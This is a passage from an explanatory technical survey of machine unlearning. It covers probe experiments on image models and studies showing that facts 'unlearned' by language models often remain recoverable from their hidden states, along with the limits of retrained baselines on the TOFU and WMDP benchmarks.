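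The study reports no probe accuracy for the original models, but a second experiment provides a partial baseline. When CLIP classified flower photographs by matching them to captions, its accuracy was 44.7% after the researchers removed only dogs and 19.2% after they also removed cats, food and plants. Probe accuracy on the flowers was 95.4% both times, so removing plants did not measurably affect how well a probe could tell the flowers apart. These results come from a single random seed. Some of the retained image collections may also have contained dogs, which shows how hard it is to find every example of even a simple concept.

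#### Language models

In a language model, the counterpart of image features is the hidden state, the vector of activations at a given layer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning deletes facts from these states or only keeps them out of the answers. They trained a small decoder on each layer to answer some of the forgotten questions, then tested it on others. On one question about a news story, models unlearned by three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to a layer near the end all produced the correct answer, 2005.

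Substantial information remained recoverable after unlearning on three standard benchmarks, which cover invented authors, news and books, and hazardous knowledge. This was true even of a method that had looked robust under earlier linear probes. Suppression therefore describes many of these results better than deletion does.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence than a high probe score on images, because the decoder has to answer questions that were not in its training set, whereas an image probe trains on labelled examples of the class it must recognise. Overlap between questions about the same article, or a lucky guess at a year, could still raise the decoder's score. The necessary control is a model that was never trained on the article.

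Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that suppression and deletion can come apart. Take a direction v in the hidden state along which a step changes every output score by nearly the same amount. The softmax function cancels a shared change, so information along v barely affects the answer. If ε is the largest remaining difference and μ is the part of the signal along v that depends on the fact, then

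information in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

N measures the spread of μ, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. If N is 15 times τ², the hidden state contains at least 2 bits of information about the fact, even when ε is zero and the output contains none.

This resembles the earlier proof for image classifiers, but the last layer of a language model has fewer directions that can hold information without affecting the output. A ten-class head reading 512 features ignores hundreds of directions. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models tested, has 4,096 hidden features and 32,000 possible output tokens, so its output layer need not ignore any direction completely. Information can still lie along directions that have little effect on the output, or in earlier layers whose contribution later layers suppress.

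Measurements on a multilingual model suggest that unlearning mostly changes the later layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), hidden states in the first two-thirds of the layers stayed very similar to those before unlearning, then diverged sharply in the remaining layers. Similarly, most of the change in ResNet-18 was in the last block.

When a concept has no labels, researchers can sometimes construct them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) pairs a memorised licence text with a paraphrase of the same length and style that the model has not memorised, and uses a linear probe to separate their hidden states. The paper's erasure method reduced the accuracy of a newly trained probe to chance at the middle layers of Mistral-7B, so linear traces of memorised text can be removed at some depths. The result does not extend to other kinds of probe, and separating one text from its paraphrase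 is a narrower task than finding all the information a model holds about a subject.

The retrained baseline is harder to carry over. It exists for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, because researchers can train a model without the chosen authors. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies use TOFU without this comparison and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, does not correspond to a defined part of the training data, so there is no agreed set of texts to leave out when retraining and no way to measure the excess over a retrained model.
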